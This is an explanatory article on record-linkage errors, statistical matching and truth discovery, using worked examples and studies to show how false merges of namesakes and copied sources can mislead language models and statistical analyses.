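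A more direct test would be to change the suspected source and see whether the error changes too. Suppose a model reads pages about both Ada Thornquists and reports that the geologist was convicted in 2009. A researcher could change the year on the bookkeeper's page to 2011 and ask again several times. If the model then usually dated the geologist's conviction to 2011, the bookkeeper's page must have influenced the answer. Zhang and colleagues did something comparable with training data by varying how often models saw each kind of invented fact.

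Auditors of published references can't use this test, because they rarely know which model an author used or what text it had processed. They may not even know whether a model made the error. Ansari also found one of the false NeurIPS references, to a paper called "Neuralrgb-d", in an early version of another paper. Ansari suspects that a model learned it there, but the NeurIPS authors could have copied it by hand.

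## What does a small share of false matches do to conclusions?

Random false matches weaken an estimated relationship in proportion to their share of all links. If 10% of links are wrong, the estimated slope is 10% too small. Errors that depend on the people or variables under study can bias the estimate more, less or in the opposite direction. A statement about one person is more vulnerable, because a single false match can make it completely false. Statisticians worked out these effects for linked databases, and applying them to language models is an inference throughout this section.

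### Weighing the evidence for a match

The standard method of record linkage dates from 1969, when Fellegi and Sunter, in *Theory for Record Linkage*, set out how to decide whether two records belong to the same person. A program compares the records field by field, using two probabilities for each field:

- *m* is the probability that the field agrees when the records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people make typing errors, move house and change their names.
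- *u* is the probability that the field agrees when the records belong to different people, which happens by coincidence.

If the field agrees, its match weight is log₂(*m*/*u*). If it disagrees, the weight is log₂((1−*m*)/(1−*u*)), which is normally negative. The program adds the weights of all the fields, and each extra point doubles the odds that the records match.

Suppose names agree in 95% of true matches and in one in 1,000 pairs of different people, and birth years agree in 98% of true matches and in one in 60 pairs of different people.

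| Field | *m* | *u* | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.95 | 1/1,000 | +9.9 | −4.3 |
| Birth year | 0.98 | 1/60 | +5.9 | −5.6 |

Two records that agree on both the name and the year have a total weight of 15.8. If they agree on the name but not the year, the total is 4.3. Fellegi and Sunter also give agreement on a rare surname more weight than agreement on a common one. A missing name has a weight of zero because it is not evidence for or against a match.

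The program links pairs that score above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one, and leaves the rest as "possible links" for a person to check. Fellegi and Sunter proved that ranking pairs by *m*/*u* leaves the fewest pairs undecided for any two error rates the user accepts. The "ambiguous" answer in Chen and Zhang's test of Mongol names served a similar purpose.

Adding the weights is valid only if the fields are independent, both among true matches and among pairs of different people. They often aren't. First names go in and out of fashion, so two women called Ada are more likely than two random women to have been born in the same decade. When the names agree, a matching birth year is therefore weaker evidence than its weight indicates, and the program will overestimate the probability of a match.

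### Why larger files produce more false matches

A weight of 15.8 means that this pattern of agreement is about 56,000 times as likely for a true match as for two different people. But a large file contains many pairs of different people, and some may agree this closely by chance. To turn the weight into a probability, the program also needs the prior odds, which are the odds that a randomly chosen pair is a match.

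Suppose that two files each list the same 10,000 people once. They form 100 million pairs, of which 10,000 are true matches, so the prior odds are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying these by *m*/*u* for each field gives the odds after the comparison:

$$\frac{1}{9{,}999} \times \frac{0.95}{1/1{,}000} \times \frac{0.98}{1/60} \approx 5.6$$

Odds of 5.6 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 85%, so if the program linked every pair that agreed on both fields, about 15% of its links would be false matches.

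Now suppose each file lists 100,000 people and the fields are just as accurate as before. The prior odds fall to 1 to 99,999 and the final odds to 0.56 to 1, so the probability that the records match is about 36%. Most pairs of records with the same name and birth year now belong to different people.

The reason is easier to see for one person. The smaller file contains, on average, 0.17 strangers who share her name and birth year, since each of the 9,999 others has a one in 60,000 chance of matching her on both. The larger file contains an average of 1.67. But each file still has only one true record of her, which agrees on both fields 93% of the time.

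A more common name has the same effect as a larger file. If one pair in 100 shared the name instead of one in 1,000, the probability in the smaller file would also be 36%. Comparing month of birth as well, with an *m* of 0.98 and a *u* of 1/12, would raise the probability in the larger file to 87%. The example assumes that everyone appears in both files. If only half the people in each of the smaller files appeared in the other, the probability would fall from 85% to 74%.

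Kamat and Gutman (2024), in *Analysis of Linked Files*, describe *m* as a measure of how reliable a field is and *u* as a measure of how poorly it distinguishes people. A low *m* tends to cause missed matches, while a high *u* tends to cause false ones. Making a file larger changes neither probability, but it gives a high *u* more chances to cause false matches.

Robach, van de Wiel and Hof (2026), in *FlexRL*, show the effect with real data. They linked the 2012 and 2014 rounds of an Italian survey of household finances, in which the true matches are known. They did this for one region, with about 1,500 people per round, and for the whole country, with 19,000 to 20,000. The three linkage programs that could process the national files all had higher false-match rates on them than on the regional files. The rates rose from 65% to 69%, from 66% to 74%, and, for the researchers' own program,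 FlexRL, from 26% to 57%. When FlexRL compared only people from the same region, its national rate fell to 31%, so one accurate extra field removed most of the increase.

Details that identify someone in a small collection may fit several people in a large one. Every tenfold increase in the number of candidates requires another 3.3 points of weight to keep the probability of a match the same. The text used to train large language models mentions far more people than a household survey does, so a name and a birth year may be weak evidence that two passages are about the same person.

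The analogy is loose, however, because a model doesn't compare pairs of records or add up weights, and it has evidence that a linkage program lacks. For example, a passage about mapping the seabed identifies Ada Thornquist the geologist better than her birth year does. More training text brings both more namesakes and more context about each person, so it's unclear whether merges should become more or less common.

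The prior odds of a match differ too, because some people are mentioned much more often than others. Suppose 99 of 100 pages with the same name are about a celebrity and one is about a dentist. Two pages picked at random have a 98% chance of being about the same person, so linking all 100 pages would look accurate on average, but every link to the dentist's page would be wrong.

If a search engine selects pages because they contain a name, all the results will match on that name, whoever they are about. Both *m* and *u* are then 1 within those results, so the name has zero weight. Only the other details can show which pages are about the same person.

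### What random errors do to a slope

People usually link files to study how something in one file relates to something in the other. Suppose one file records how many hours each student revised and another records their test scores. On average, students revise for 10 hours and score 60, and each extra hour adds 2 points, so the slope is 2.

Let λ be the share of links that are wrong, and suppose that each wrong link attaches a random student's score. A student who revised for *x* hours then has a probability of 1−λ of getting the right score, which is 60 + 2(*x*−10) on average. Otherwise the student gets someone else's score, which is 60 on average however long the first student revised. The expected score in the linked data is therefore

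$$(1-\lambda)\,[60 + 2(x-10)] + \lambda \cdot 60 = 60 + 2(1-\lambda)(x-10).$$

If λ is 0.1, the slope is 1.8 instead of 2, because random links pull the high and low averages towards the middle. Students who revised for 20 hours should average 80, but 10% of them receive scores that average 60, so the group's average falls to 78. Students who did not revise should average 40, but their average rises to 42 for the same reason.

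In general, a true slope of β becomes (1−λ)β. Neter, Maynes and Ramanathan described this effect in 1965, and *New Methods for Small Area Estimation with Linkage Uncertainty* (Briscolini, Di Consiglio and colleagues, 2017) credits them as the first to illustrate it. *Regression Analysis of Data Files that Are Computer Matched* (Scheuren and Winkler, 1993) updated their work after better methods of estimating match probabilities became available.

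Comparisons between two groups follow the same rule. In *Causal Record Linkage*, Robach, Hof and colleagues (2026) prove that the estimated effect of a treatment shrinks by the expected false-match rate, assuming, among other things, that the treatment and control groups are otherwise comparable. If exercise raises a measure of bone density by 5 units and 10% of the links are wrong, the linked data will show an effect of 4.5 units on average, because some people who exercised are linked to the results of people who didn't, and vice versa.

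These losses are modest. With 1% of links wrong, the slope in the example would be 1.98, and most studies have larger problems. If the program had only shuffled scores among the students, the average test score wouldn't change, because the scores themselves would be the same.

Collecting more data doesn't correct the slope. With a million students and the same 10% of wrong links, the estimate would still be close to 1.8, and the confidence interval, a range meant to show how far chance might have moved the estimate, would be very narrow around that wrong number. If the matching errors are random and an analyst has a good estimate of the false-match rate λ, dividing the slope by 1−λ recovers the right answer, here 1.8/0.9 = 2.

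### When the errors depend on the data

Linkage programs do not choose wrong people at random. They choose people who resemble the right person in name, age or address, and those characteristics may be related to whatever the study is about. In the FlexRL paper, Robach and colleagues give a more general formula for the slope:

$$\beta_{\text{linked}} = (1-\lambda)\,\beta_{\text{true links}} + \lambda\,\beta_{\text{false links}}$$

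The last term contains the slope an analyst would find using only the false links. The formula assumes that the explanatory variable, such as hours of revision, has the same average and spread among true and false links.

With random errors, the slope among false links is zero, which gives the classic result. If it is 2, the same as among true links, the errors don't change the overall slope. This could happen if hours and scores were related only through age and every false link joined two students of the same age. If the slope among false links is −3, then 10% of wrong links turn a slope of 2 into 1.5, a loss of 25%. If the true slope is zero but the slope among false links is 3, the same share of wrong links produces a slope of 0.3 in the linked data, although no such relationship exists.

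Bukke and Slawski (2025), in *Relaxing the Assumption of Strongly Non-Informative Linkage Error in Secondary Regression Analysis*, simulated linkage errors that depend on the data. In each of 1,000 simulations, they generated 1,000 records with a true slope of −1 and ran an ordinary regression on the linked data. About 30% of the links were wrong, and wrong links were much more common among records with low values of the explanatory variable.

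The classic formula predicts a slope of −0.70. The average slope was about −0.88, so the bias was 12% instead of 30%. The wrong links mostly swapped outcomes among records that all had low values, so much of the relationship remained. An analyst who assumed random errors and divided by 0.7 would get about −1.26, which is further from the true slope than the uncorrected estimate.

Even with a smaller bias, none of the 1,000 intervals contained the true slope, although 95% of them should have. The estimates typically differed from their average by about 0.01, but that average was 0.12 away from the truth. Anyone who judged the estimates by how well they agreed with each other would have trusted them.

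Bukke and Slawski's own method also estimates how the chance of a wrong link depends on the explanatory variable. It removed almost all of the bias, and 98% of its intervals contained the true slope. However, analysts must know which variables predict the errors to use it, and they often lack that information when another organisation linked the data.

False merges in language models are also unlikely to be random. The experiments on knowledge overshadowing suggest that common facts displace rare ones more often than the reverse. Suppose a researcher asks a model which prizes 1,000 little-known scientists have won. If the model sometimes answers with facts about more famous namesakes, the scientists will appear to have won more prizes than they did. A larger sample would not remove that error, because the mistakes are all in the same direction.

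### When the link itself is the finding

In the example of the students, a link only brings two pieces of information together. In other studies, whether a link exists is itself the information. When researchers compare a list of patients with a register of deaths, they count patients with a link as dead and the rest as alive.

Doidge and Harron point out that the two linkage errors then work in opposite directions. A false match makes a living patient appear dead, while a missed match makes a dead patient appear alive. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have died, and the program misses ten of the deaths and wrongly links ten living patients to the register. The study correctly reports 100 deaths but is wrong about 20 patients. If the missed deaths were mostly among men and the false ones mostly among women, it would also be wrong about which sex was more likely to die.

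A false match doesn't always produce a false statement. If the program links a patient who has died to someone else's death record, the linked data will correctly show that the patient is dead but probably give the wrong date of death. Doidge and Harron therefore advise analysts to ask what a link means in their own study before estimating how much harm an error does.

Such links can also determine who is in a study. A researcher might include only people who appear in a disease register, or exclude everyone who appears in a register of deaths. False matches then add people who don't belong or remove people who do, so the study describes the wrong group even if the rest of its data are accurate.

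When few people have a true match, false matches can easily outnumber true ones. Suppose a program checks 10,000 people against a register of convictions, and ten of them have one. It finds all ten, but it also wrongly links 0.5% of the others, which is about 50 people. Of the 60 people it links, 83% have no conviction, even though the program is right about more than 99% of the people it checked.

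The AI Overviews about Ashley MacIsaac resembled a search of an offender register, since connecting him to a report about another man was enough to make him appear to be an offender. Search tools probably have difficulty with accusations because most people whose names are looked up have committed no serious crime, so even a low rate of wrong connections could produce a large share of the accusations that appear. No study seems to have measured that share.

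### When two people become one

A false match can also change the number of people in a study. Doidge and Harron explain that this risk exists whenever researchers need linkage to tell people apart, as in their example of hospital admissions.

Merging does the most damage to facts that depend on more than one record, such as whether a patient was readmitted. A fact from one record, such as the reason for the first admission, may be unaffected. In text, the most vulnerable statements would be those that combine several facts, such as Dick Hanley's apparent age at death.

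False matches can also remove people from an analysis. Doidge and Harron describe a comparison of two services that leaves out anyone who used both. If a program wrongly links a customer of one service to a customer of the other, they look like one person who used both, and the analysis drops them. Because neither person appears in the results, they leave no suspicious detail there that someone might check.

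False matches also lower estimates of a population's size made from two incomplete lists, and Briscolini and colleagues warn that the reduction can be severe. Researchers make these estimates by multiplying the lengths of the lists and dividing by the number of people on both. If two lists of 1,000 people have 100 in common, the estimate is 1,000 × 1,000 / 100, or 10,000. Ten false matches would raise the apparent overlap to 110 and lower the estimate to 9,091. The error is again proportional, since 9% of the 110 links are wrong and the estimate is 9% too low.

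### An HIV study with many wrong links

Most research on linkage errors uses data from rich countries, where the errors are rare. Rentsch, Harron and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of linkage quality on inferences drawn from analyses using data*, studied a rural part of Tanzania where names and birth dates are often unreliable. They asked whether people diagnosed with HIV at a clinic registered for treatment sooner than people diagnosed in a village survey.

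Rentsch and colleagues had trustworthy links between 405 patients and a population database of almost 100,000 records, because fieldworkers had identified the right records by talking to the patients and looking at lists of their household members. They then had a program link the same people without help, using a method based on Fellegi and Sunter's, and repeated the analysis at four thresholds.

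The hazard ratio in the table compares how fast the two groups registered. A ratio of 5 means that, at any given time, people diagnosed at a clinic were registering at five times the rate of those diagnosed in the survey.

| Links used | Number of links | False-match rate | Share of true matches found | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy links | 405 | – | – | 4.98 (3.34–7.42) |
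| Loosest threshold | 405 | 39% | 61% | 2.76 (1.73–4.41) |
| Low threshold | 359 | 35% | 58% | 3.32 (2.00–5.51) |
| Medium threshold | 235 | 26% | 43% | 2.37 (0.96–5.87) |
| Strictest threshold | 106 | 10% | 23% | 1.70 (0.17–16.87) |

At the loosest threshold, nearly four in ten links were wrong, and the hazard ratio fell from about 5 to less than 3. Researchers would still have correctly concluded that clinic patients registered sooner, but they would have greatly underestimated the difference.

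The classic formula predicts this result well. Analysts estimate hazard ratios on a logarithmic scale, where the true value is 1.61. Reducing that by 39% gives a ratio of about 2.7, compared with the observed 2.76. The close agreement may be partly luck, because the formula is for ordinary regression and these errors were not random. False matches were more common among people diagnosed at a clinic than among those diagnosed in the survey. They were also less likely than true matches to show that someone had registered for treatment, except at the strictest threshold. That would make sense if a wrong link usually led to a resident who didn't have HIV and so had no reason to register.

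The formula fails at the strictest threshold. With only 10% of links wrong, it predicts a hazard ratio of about 4.2, but the estimate was 1.70. The program had discarded so many people that the estimate was almost meaningless, with an interval that included both a large disadvantage for clinic patients and an enormous advantage. Reducing false matches did not bring the estimate closer to the truth in this study, because it also removed three-quarters of the true matches.

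### Why stricter linking can introduce another bias

A smaller sample would matter less if the people who remained were typical, but often they aren't. In the FlexRL paper, Robach and colleagues divide the error in a slope into two parts:

$$\beta_{\text{linked}} - \beta = \underbrace{(\beta_{\text{true links}} - \beta)}_{\text{sampling bias}} + \underbrace{(\beta_{\text{linked}} - \beta_{\text{true links}})}_{\text{contamination bias}}$$

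False matches cause contamination bias, and missed matches can cause sampling bias even if every link is right, because the people the program linked may differ from those it missed. Suppose the true slope is 2, but it is 2.2 among the students with correct links. The sampling bias is then +0.2. If 10% of the links are wrong at random, the estimate falls to 1.98, a contamination bias of −0.22. The estimate is close to the true slope only because the two errors nearly cancel.

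Robach and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with people in one Italian region who said in 2012 and again in 2014 when they expected to retire. They linked the two rounds at different thresholds and compared the resulting slopes between the two answers with the slope for the 898 people known to be in both rounds. False matches distorted the slope at a low threshold, and unrepresentative true matches distorted it at a very high one. A threshold in between came closer to the right slope, although 16% of its links were wrong and it found only 26% of the true matches. They chose this threshold by a rule of thumb whose reliability they have not assessed, and one success is weak support for the rule.

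Strict linking tends to keep people with unusual characteristics, because they are easier to identify. In their paper on causal effects, Robach and colleagues give the example of an American study of women's health, in which a strict program might leave out white women aged 30 to 35 because too many of them have similar records.

*Fiddling Around with Nonmatches and Mismatches*, an older study by Scheuren and Oh, shows how false matches distort a result. Scheuren and Oh linked people in a 1973 US survey to their social security records. They had a possible social security number for 90,815 people, but some of the numbers were wrong, so they tried four rules for accepting a link. The first three rules used up to five other details: surname, age, race, sex and month of birth. In the survey as a whole, 18.9% of people earned at least $9,000 a year.

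| Rule for accepting a link | Estimated false matches | False-match rate | Estimated missed matches | Linked people earning $9,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five details agree | 18 | 0.02% | 12,686 | 20.4% |
| Surname agrees | 509 | 0.60% | 4,178 | 19.5% |
| Usually at least four details agree | 373 | 0.43% | 2,425 | 19.2% |
| Accept every number | 1,853 | 2.04% | 0 | 19.0% |

The strictest rule made almost no false matches but produced the least representative sample, with too many people on higher incomes. Accepting every number gave the best earnings figure but the most false matches. The third rule made fewer errors of both kinds than the surname rule because it used more evidence. Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

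Controlling false matches does not guarantee a good answer. Harron, Hagger-Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *Utilising identifier error variation in linkage of large administrative data sources*, tested this with simulated hospital records based on real English ones. They set the threshold to keep false matches to 1% and estimated the share of patients who returned to hospital within a year. The true figure was 8.8%, but standard match weights gave 7.4%. The estimate was 6.9% when records with one wrong field were more likely to have others.

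The main problem was that the standard weights found only 79% of true matches. Fields were also wrong or missing more often for some groups than for others. For example, 83% of infants' records had no postcode, so a missing postcode was poor evidence that two records belonged to different children. When Harron and colleagues calculated separate weights by age, sex and ethnic group, the estimate rose to 8.7%.

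A similar bias could affect a language model that answers only when it is sure whom a question is about. It would make fewer false merges but would probably answer more questions about people with distinctive names than about people with common ones. Anyone who measured its accuracy only on answered questions would miss this difference.

### Averages and individuals

How much a false match matters depends on whether the conclusion is about a group or a person. A presentation by Statistics Canada (2014) gives the example of a man called John Smith. A study of consumer preferences may not need the right John Smith, as long as the one in the data is typical, but a study that links people to death records does.

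If 10% of the students' scores in the earlier example are assigned at random, the average score is unchanged and the slope is 10% too small. But a teacher who looks up a student whose link is wrong will see another student's score, even though the other 90% of links are right. That score might be 40 points out, and the student could lose a university place because of it.

People often ask language models about one person, company or law at a time, so the figures for averages are usually too reassuring. Those figures are more relevant when someone uses a model to collect data on thousands of cases, but only if the mistakes are close to random.

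An answer about one person can also combine many facts. Suppose that each fact has a 2% chance of coming from a namesake, independently of the others. An answer with ten facts then has a probability of

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%$$

of containing at least one that belongs to someone else. The facts may not be independent, though. If the model takes all ten from a single web page, and there is a 2% chance that the page is about a namesake, only 2% of such answers contain a wrong fact, but every fact in those answers comes from a page about the wrong person. The share of wrong facts is 2% in both cases.

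## What can go wrong when sources share no records, or copy each other?

Combining sources can't show how two facts are related if no source records both for the same people. When several sources copy one report, their agreement adds no evidence beyond that report. Both problems arise in data fusion. Statisticians often use that term for joining files about different people, which they also call statistical matching, while computer scientists use it for deciding what to believe when sources about the same thing disagree.

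### Joining files about different people

Record linkage needs people who appear in both files. *Uncertainty analysis in statistical matching* deals with surveys that have nobody in common. Suppose one survey records households' income, another records different households' spending, and both record age, region and household size. Statisticians call the shared variables X, and here income is Y and spending is Z.

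To study income and spending together when they come from separate surveys, an analyst can give each household in the income survey the spending of a similar household in the spending survey, its "statistical twin". According to *Data Fusion for Joining Income and Consumption Information* (2020), most data fusions in practice seem to use some version of this method. If a couple in Leeds earns £60,000 and their twin in York spends £20,000, the new file will contain a household that earns £60,000 and spends £20,000. This false merge is deliberate. The analyst knows the household doesn't exist, but hopes the patterns in the whole file are still right.

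*Constructing a New Data Base from Existing Microdata Sets* (Okner, 1972) described an early example, the 1966 MERGE File, which combined a household survey with tax data. The economist Christopher Sims objected that the procedure implicitly assumed that the variables found only in the survey were independent of those found only in the tax data, given the variables that both shared. A US Treasury paper (1978) recounts the dispute, in which the economist Jon Peck defended the assumption. The paper also warns that a merged file can be "seductive" because each record looks as if it describes a single person, although merging cannot create information that neither file had.

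Sims's point concerns what statisticians now call the conditional independence assumption. Under this assumption, knowing Y gives no information about Z among people with the same X. In the example, this means that high-earning households spend no more than low-earning households of the same age, region and size, which is hard to believe. Koo, Lim and Sohn (2026), in *Statistical Matching via Schrödinger Bridge beyond Conditional Independence*, also point out that under this assumption the imported variable can't improve predictions of Y for anyone whose X is already known.

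Statistical matching is riskier than filling gaps in a single survey. The US National Academies explain that analysts working with a single survey usually fill in a small share of the values and can use the complete records as a guide. Statistical matching fills in a variable for every record, with no complete records to learn from.

### How much the files leave open

A correlation, written ρ, measures how closely two variables move together, from −1 to 1. The correlation between Y and Z depends on three others:

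$$\rho_{YZ} = \rho_{XY}\,\rho_{XZ} + \rho_{YZ\cdot X}\sqrt{(1-\rho_{XY}^2)(1-\rho_{XZ}^2)}$$

One file gives the correlation of X with Y, and the other gives the correlation of X with Z. Neither gives ρ<sub>YZ·X</sub>, the correlation that remains between Y and Z after allowing for X. Assuming that Y and Z are independent given X sets it to zero. Setting it to −1 and 1 instead gives the lowest and highest values of ρ<sub>YZ</sub> that fit the data.

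Suppose X has a correlation of 0.6 with income and 0.5 with spending. If we assume that income and spending are unrelated once X is known, the correlation between them is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Without that assumption, the correlation could differ from 0.30 by up to √((1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.5²)), or about 0.69, so the data allow anything from −0.39 to 0.99. Higher earners might tend to spend somewhat less than other people, or spending might rise almost perfectly in line with income.

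| X with Y | X with Z | Y with Z, if conditionally independent | Y with Z, range the data allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | −0.39 to 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.28 to 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.37 to 0.62 |

The middle row is an example from Rodgers (1984) that the National Academies repeat. Correlations of 0.8 are high for survey data, but the range is very wide. *Semiparametric Inference for Partially Identifiable Data Fusion Estimands via Double Machine Learning* (2025) notes that the range is narrow if X is very closely correlated with either Y or Z, as in the last row. Larger surveys don't help much, because they only measure the two known correlations more precisely.

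The same paper estimates the range itself. One of its examples is lending in the United States, where the law prevents lenders from collecting information on race. Researchers can combine loan applications with census data, but they never see an applicant's race and the loan decision in the same record.

Analysts can't check the assumption with the two files alone. *Cross-Block Conditioning in Deep Boltzmann Machines for Statistical Data Fusion* (2026) could test its predictions only because its test records contained both Y and Z, and it states that someone with real fusion data could not do this. Good results on such tests are therefore weak evidence that a method will work where nobody can check its predictions.

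The same arithmetic applies to a language model that combines two documents. Suppose one survey finds that half of a town's pensioners drive, and another finds that half of them take sleeping pills. A model asked how many do both might multiply the two and answer a quarter. But the surveys alone are consistent with any answer from none to half. A model could narrow that range if it had learned something relevant in training, such as how many people stop driving when they start taking the pills. No published study seems to have measured how often models fill this kind of gap with an unstated assumption.

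### Deciding which source to believe

In the other kind of data fusion, the sources describe the same things but disagree. The simplest solution is a majority vote. Truth discovery improves on it by estimating how accurate each source is, although nobody has told the program which answers are right:

1. Treat all the sources as equally accurate, and estimate which answer to each question is most likely to be true.
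2. Estimate each source's accuracy from how well its answers agree with those estimates.
3. Estimate the answers again, giving more weight to the more accurate sources.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

For yes-or-no questions, a source with accuracy *A* gets a weight of ln(*A*/(1−*A*)). The weight is 1.39 for a source that is right 80% of the time and 0.41 for one that is right 60% of the time, so one 80% source outweighs three 60% sources that disagree with it.

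This works badly when sources copy each other. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, give an example with five sources that state where five computer scientists work. Source 1 is right about everyone. Sources 4 and 5 copied from source 3, and made some errors while copying. (MSR is Microsoft Research, and UWisc and UW are the universities of Wisconsin and Washington.)

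| Source | Stonebraker | Dewitt | Bernstein | Carey | Halevy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MIT | MSR | MSR | UCI | Google |
| 2 | Berkeley | MSR | MSR | AT&T | Google |
| 3 | MIT | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |
| 4 | MIT | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |
| 5 | MS | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |

A majority vote gets Dewitt, Carey and Halevy wrong. Step 2 makes this worse by estimating each source's accuracy from its agreement with the majority. Sources 3 and 4 agree with the majority about all five people, so the program estimates their accuracy at 100%. Source 1 agrees about only two, so its estimate is 40%. In fact, source 1 is 100% accurate and sources 3 and 4 are 40% accurate.

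### How shared mistakes reveal copying

Two good sources often agree because both are right, so agreement alone is poor evidence of copying. A shared mistake is much better evidence, because there are usually many ways to be wrong.

Suppose independent sources are wrong about 20% of questions, each question has ten equally likely wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of its answers. Two independent sources will give the same wrong answer to 0.2²/10 = 0.4% of questions. If one copies the other, this rises to about 16%. Under the formula of Dong and colleagues, each shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds of copying by about 40. Each shared right answer multiplies them by only 1.2, and each disagreement divides them by 5.

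Sources 3 and 4 share three mistakes and two right answers, which makes copying between them about 94,000 times more likely than it was before the comparison. Sources 1 and 2 share three right answers and disagree twice, which makes copying between them about 14 times less likely. Without sources 4 and 5, a vote gets everyone right except Carey, for whom the remaining three sources all give different answers. Source 1 now has the best record, so its answer breaks the tie, and that answer is right.

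Detecting copying this way requires knowing which answers are mistakes, which is what the program is meant to work out. Dong and colleagues therefore add copying to the loop, so that the program estimates the answers, the sources' accuracy and the copying in turn. It has to allow for copying from the start, because if it began with the majority's answers, sources 3 and 4 would seem to share only true answers, while sources 1 and 2 would seem to share two mistakes.

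Dong and colleagues report that the method made truth discovery significantly more accurate on real and artificial data. It gives copiers less weight instead of ignoring them, since a copier may check some of what it copies or add facts of its own. A shared mistake is weaker evidence of copying on yes-or-no questions, because there is only one wrong answer. With the same figures, it would multiply the odds of copying by only about four.

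*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) applies a similar idea to language models. The method splits a draft summary into atomic claims, checks whether each source supports each claim, and scores the sources without needing the right answers.

All these methods require someone to have correctly decided which sources are about the same thing. Suppose one directory lists Ada Thornquist's birth year as 1958 and another lists it as 1963, because the first entry is for a geologist and the second is for a bookkeeper with the same name. Truth discovery would choose one year and lower its estimate of the other directory's accuracy, although both were right. Nothing in its output would indicate that there were two women. The way the method works therefore suggests that it can turn an unnoticed false merge into a confident answer.

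### Three reports or one?

Suppose a yes-or-no claim is as likely to be true as false, and three independent sources, each right 80% of the time, all say that it is true. The probability that they are right is

$$\frac{0.8^3}{0.8^3 + 0.2^3} \approx 98.5\%.$$

If two of them copied the first, there is only one independent source, and the probability is 80%. A reader who didn't notice the copying would expect to be wrong about one time in 65, but would actually be wrong one time in five.

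In record linkage terms, the reader who fails to see that the three documents have the same origin has missed a match between sources. This is the opposite error to a false merge, but it also produces too much confidence. A false match between sources, which treats independent reports as copies, produces too little confidence. The reader would be only 80% confident when the evidence justified 98.5%.

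Many sources are neither independent nor exact copies. Two journalists might interview the same witness and each learn something different. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite an older formula for sources whose errors follow a normal distribution, with the same spread and a correlation of ρ between any two of them. The number of independent sources that *k* such sources are worth is

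$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

With a correlation of 0.3, ten sources are worth 2.7 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above 3.3. The same problem arises when several language models answer the same question. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) reports an experiment by Kohli in which nine models, acting as judges, provided about as much information as two independent votes. By the formula above, that would imply a correlation of about 0.44.

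Copying can also make a false merge look better supported. Suppose three newspapers reprint one agency story about the bookkeeper's conviction, and a model attributes the conviction to the geologist. Its answer can cite all three newspapers. Someone who discovered the copying would count them as one source, but would still not know that the story was about another woman.

### Do language models discount copies?

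Copies are common in the news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% were nearly identical to an article from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out most of the collection it was drawn from, including many matching articles.

They then tested whether copies persuade language models. They showed four models false claims about invented people, so that the reports were almost the only evidence the models had. The table shows how often each model accepted the claim.

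| Model | One report | Three identical reports from different outlets | The same, with a note that they are one source | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The models couldn't have known that the claims were false, and they accepted true claims about invented people almost as often, so accepting a claim is not necessarily a mistake here. The problem is that identical reports made the two small models far more likely to believe a claim, as the first two columns of figures show. Telling them about the copying made no significant difference. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims, so it seems to have responded to the number of outlets.

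Gemini 2.5 Pro did respond to the note, but too strongly. Three copies of one report should be as convincing as the report alone, which led the model to accept the claim 64% of the time. Given the three copies and the note, it never accepted the claim and usually called it false.

The results are less clear with real web pages. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave four models documents that opposed their initial answers to controversial questions. Paraphrases of a single document changed more of the answers (70% to 77%) than distinct documents did (63% to 68%). But when an answer did change, it took fewer distinct documents (1.3 to 1.5 on average) than paraphrases (1.7 to 2.2).

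A model can also recognise that two sources are related and still count them as independent evidence. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, studied this using medical trials that had produced more than one paper. In one example, GPT-5.5 read the main report of a migraine drug trial and was asked which of two further papers came from an independent trial. It chose correctly all ten times. But when it was given the later paper from the same trial and asked to weigh the evidence, it counted that paper as independent corroboration all five times. It made the same error with two other treatments, but never with exact repeats.

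In each of two later comparisons, labelling the papers by trial and telling the model to combine evidence from the same trial reduced this error from four times in five to none. This did not help two smaller models. The tests repeated questions about a handful of treatments, so they show that the error happens but not how common it is.

The best recent models can calculate a probability from several reports almost perfectly when told how the sources are related. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports, three from each of two sources, and stated how reliable the reports were and how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave the right probability, to within 0.001, in all but three of 5,952 answers. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, counted three fully dependent reports as 2.9 independent ones.

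An instruction to use only one report from each source almost eliminated Haiku's error when the reports were fully dependent. The same instruction made Opus and Sol less accurate when the reports were independent, because they followed it and discarded useful evidence. Search results rarely show how their pages depend on each other, so these scores don't measure how well the models would do with ordinary web pages.

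Software can try to remove the copies before they reach the model. Metales and colleagues used a detector that compares runs of words. It recognised 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that language models had reworded, so they added a check for new people, places or organisations in the later article. In a trial with real articles into which they had inserted claims, they kept one article from each group of apparent copies. The share of false claims that the language model phi4 accepted fell from around 60% to 9% for plain copies and 14% for reworded ones, while the share of true claims it accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points. However, the added check recognised only 17% of the articles that human journalists had derived from a shared source.

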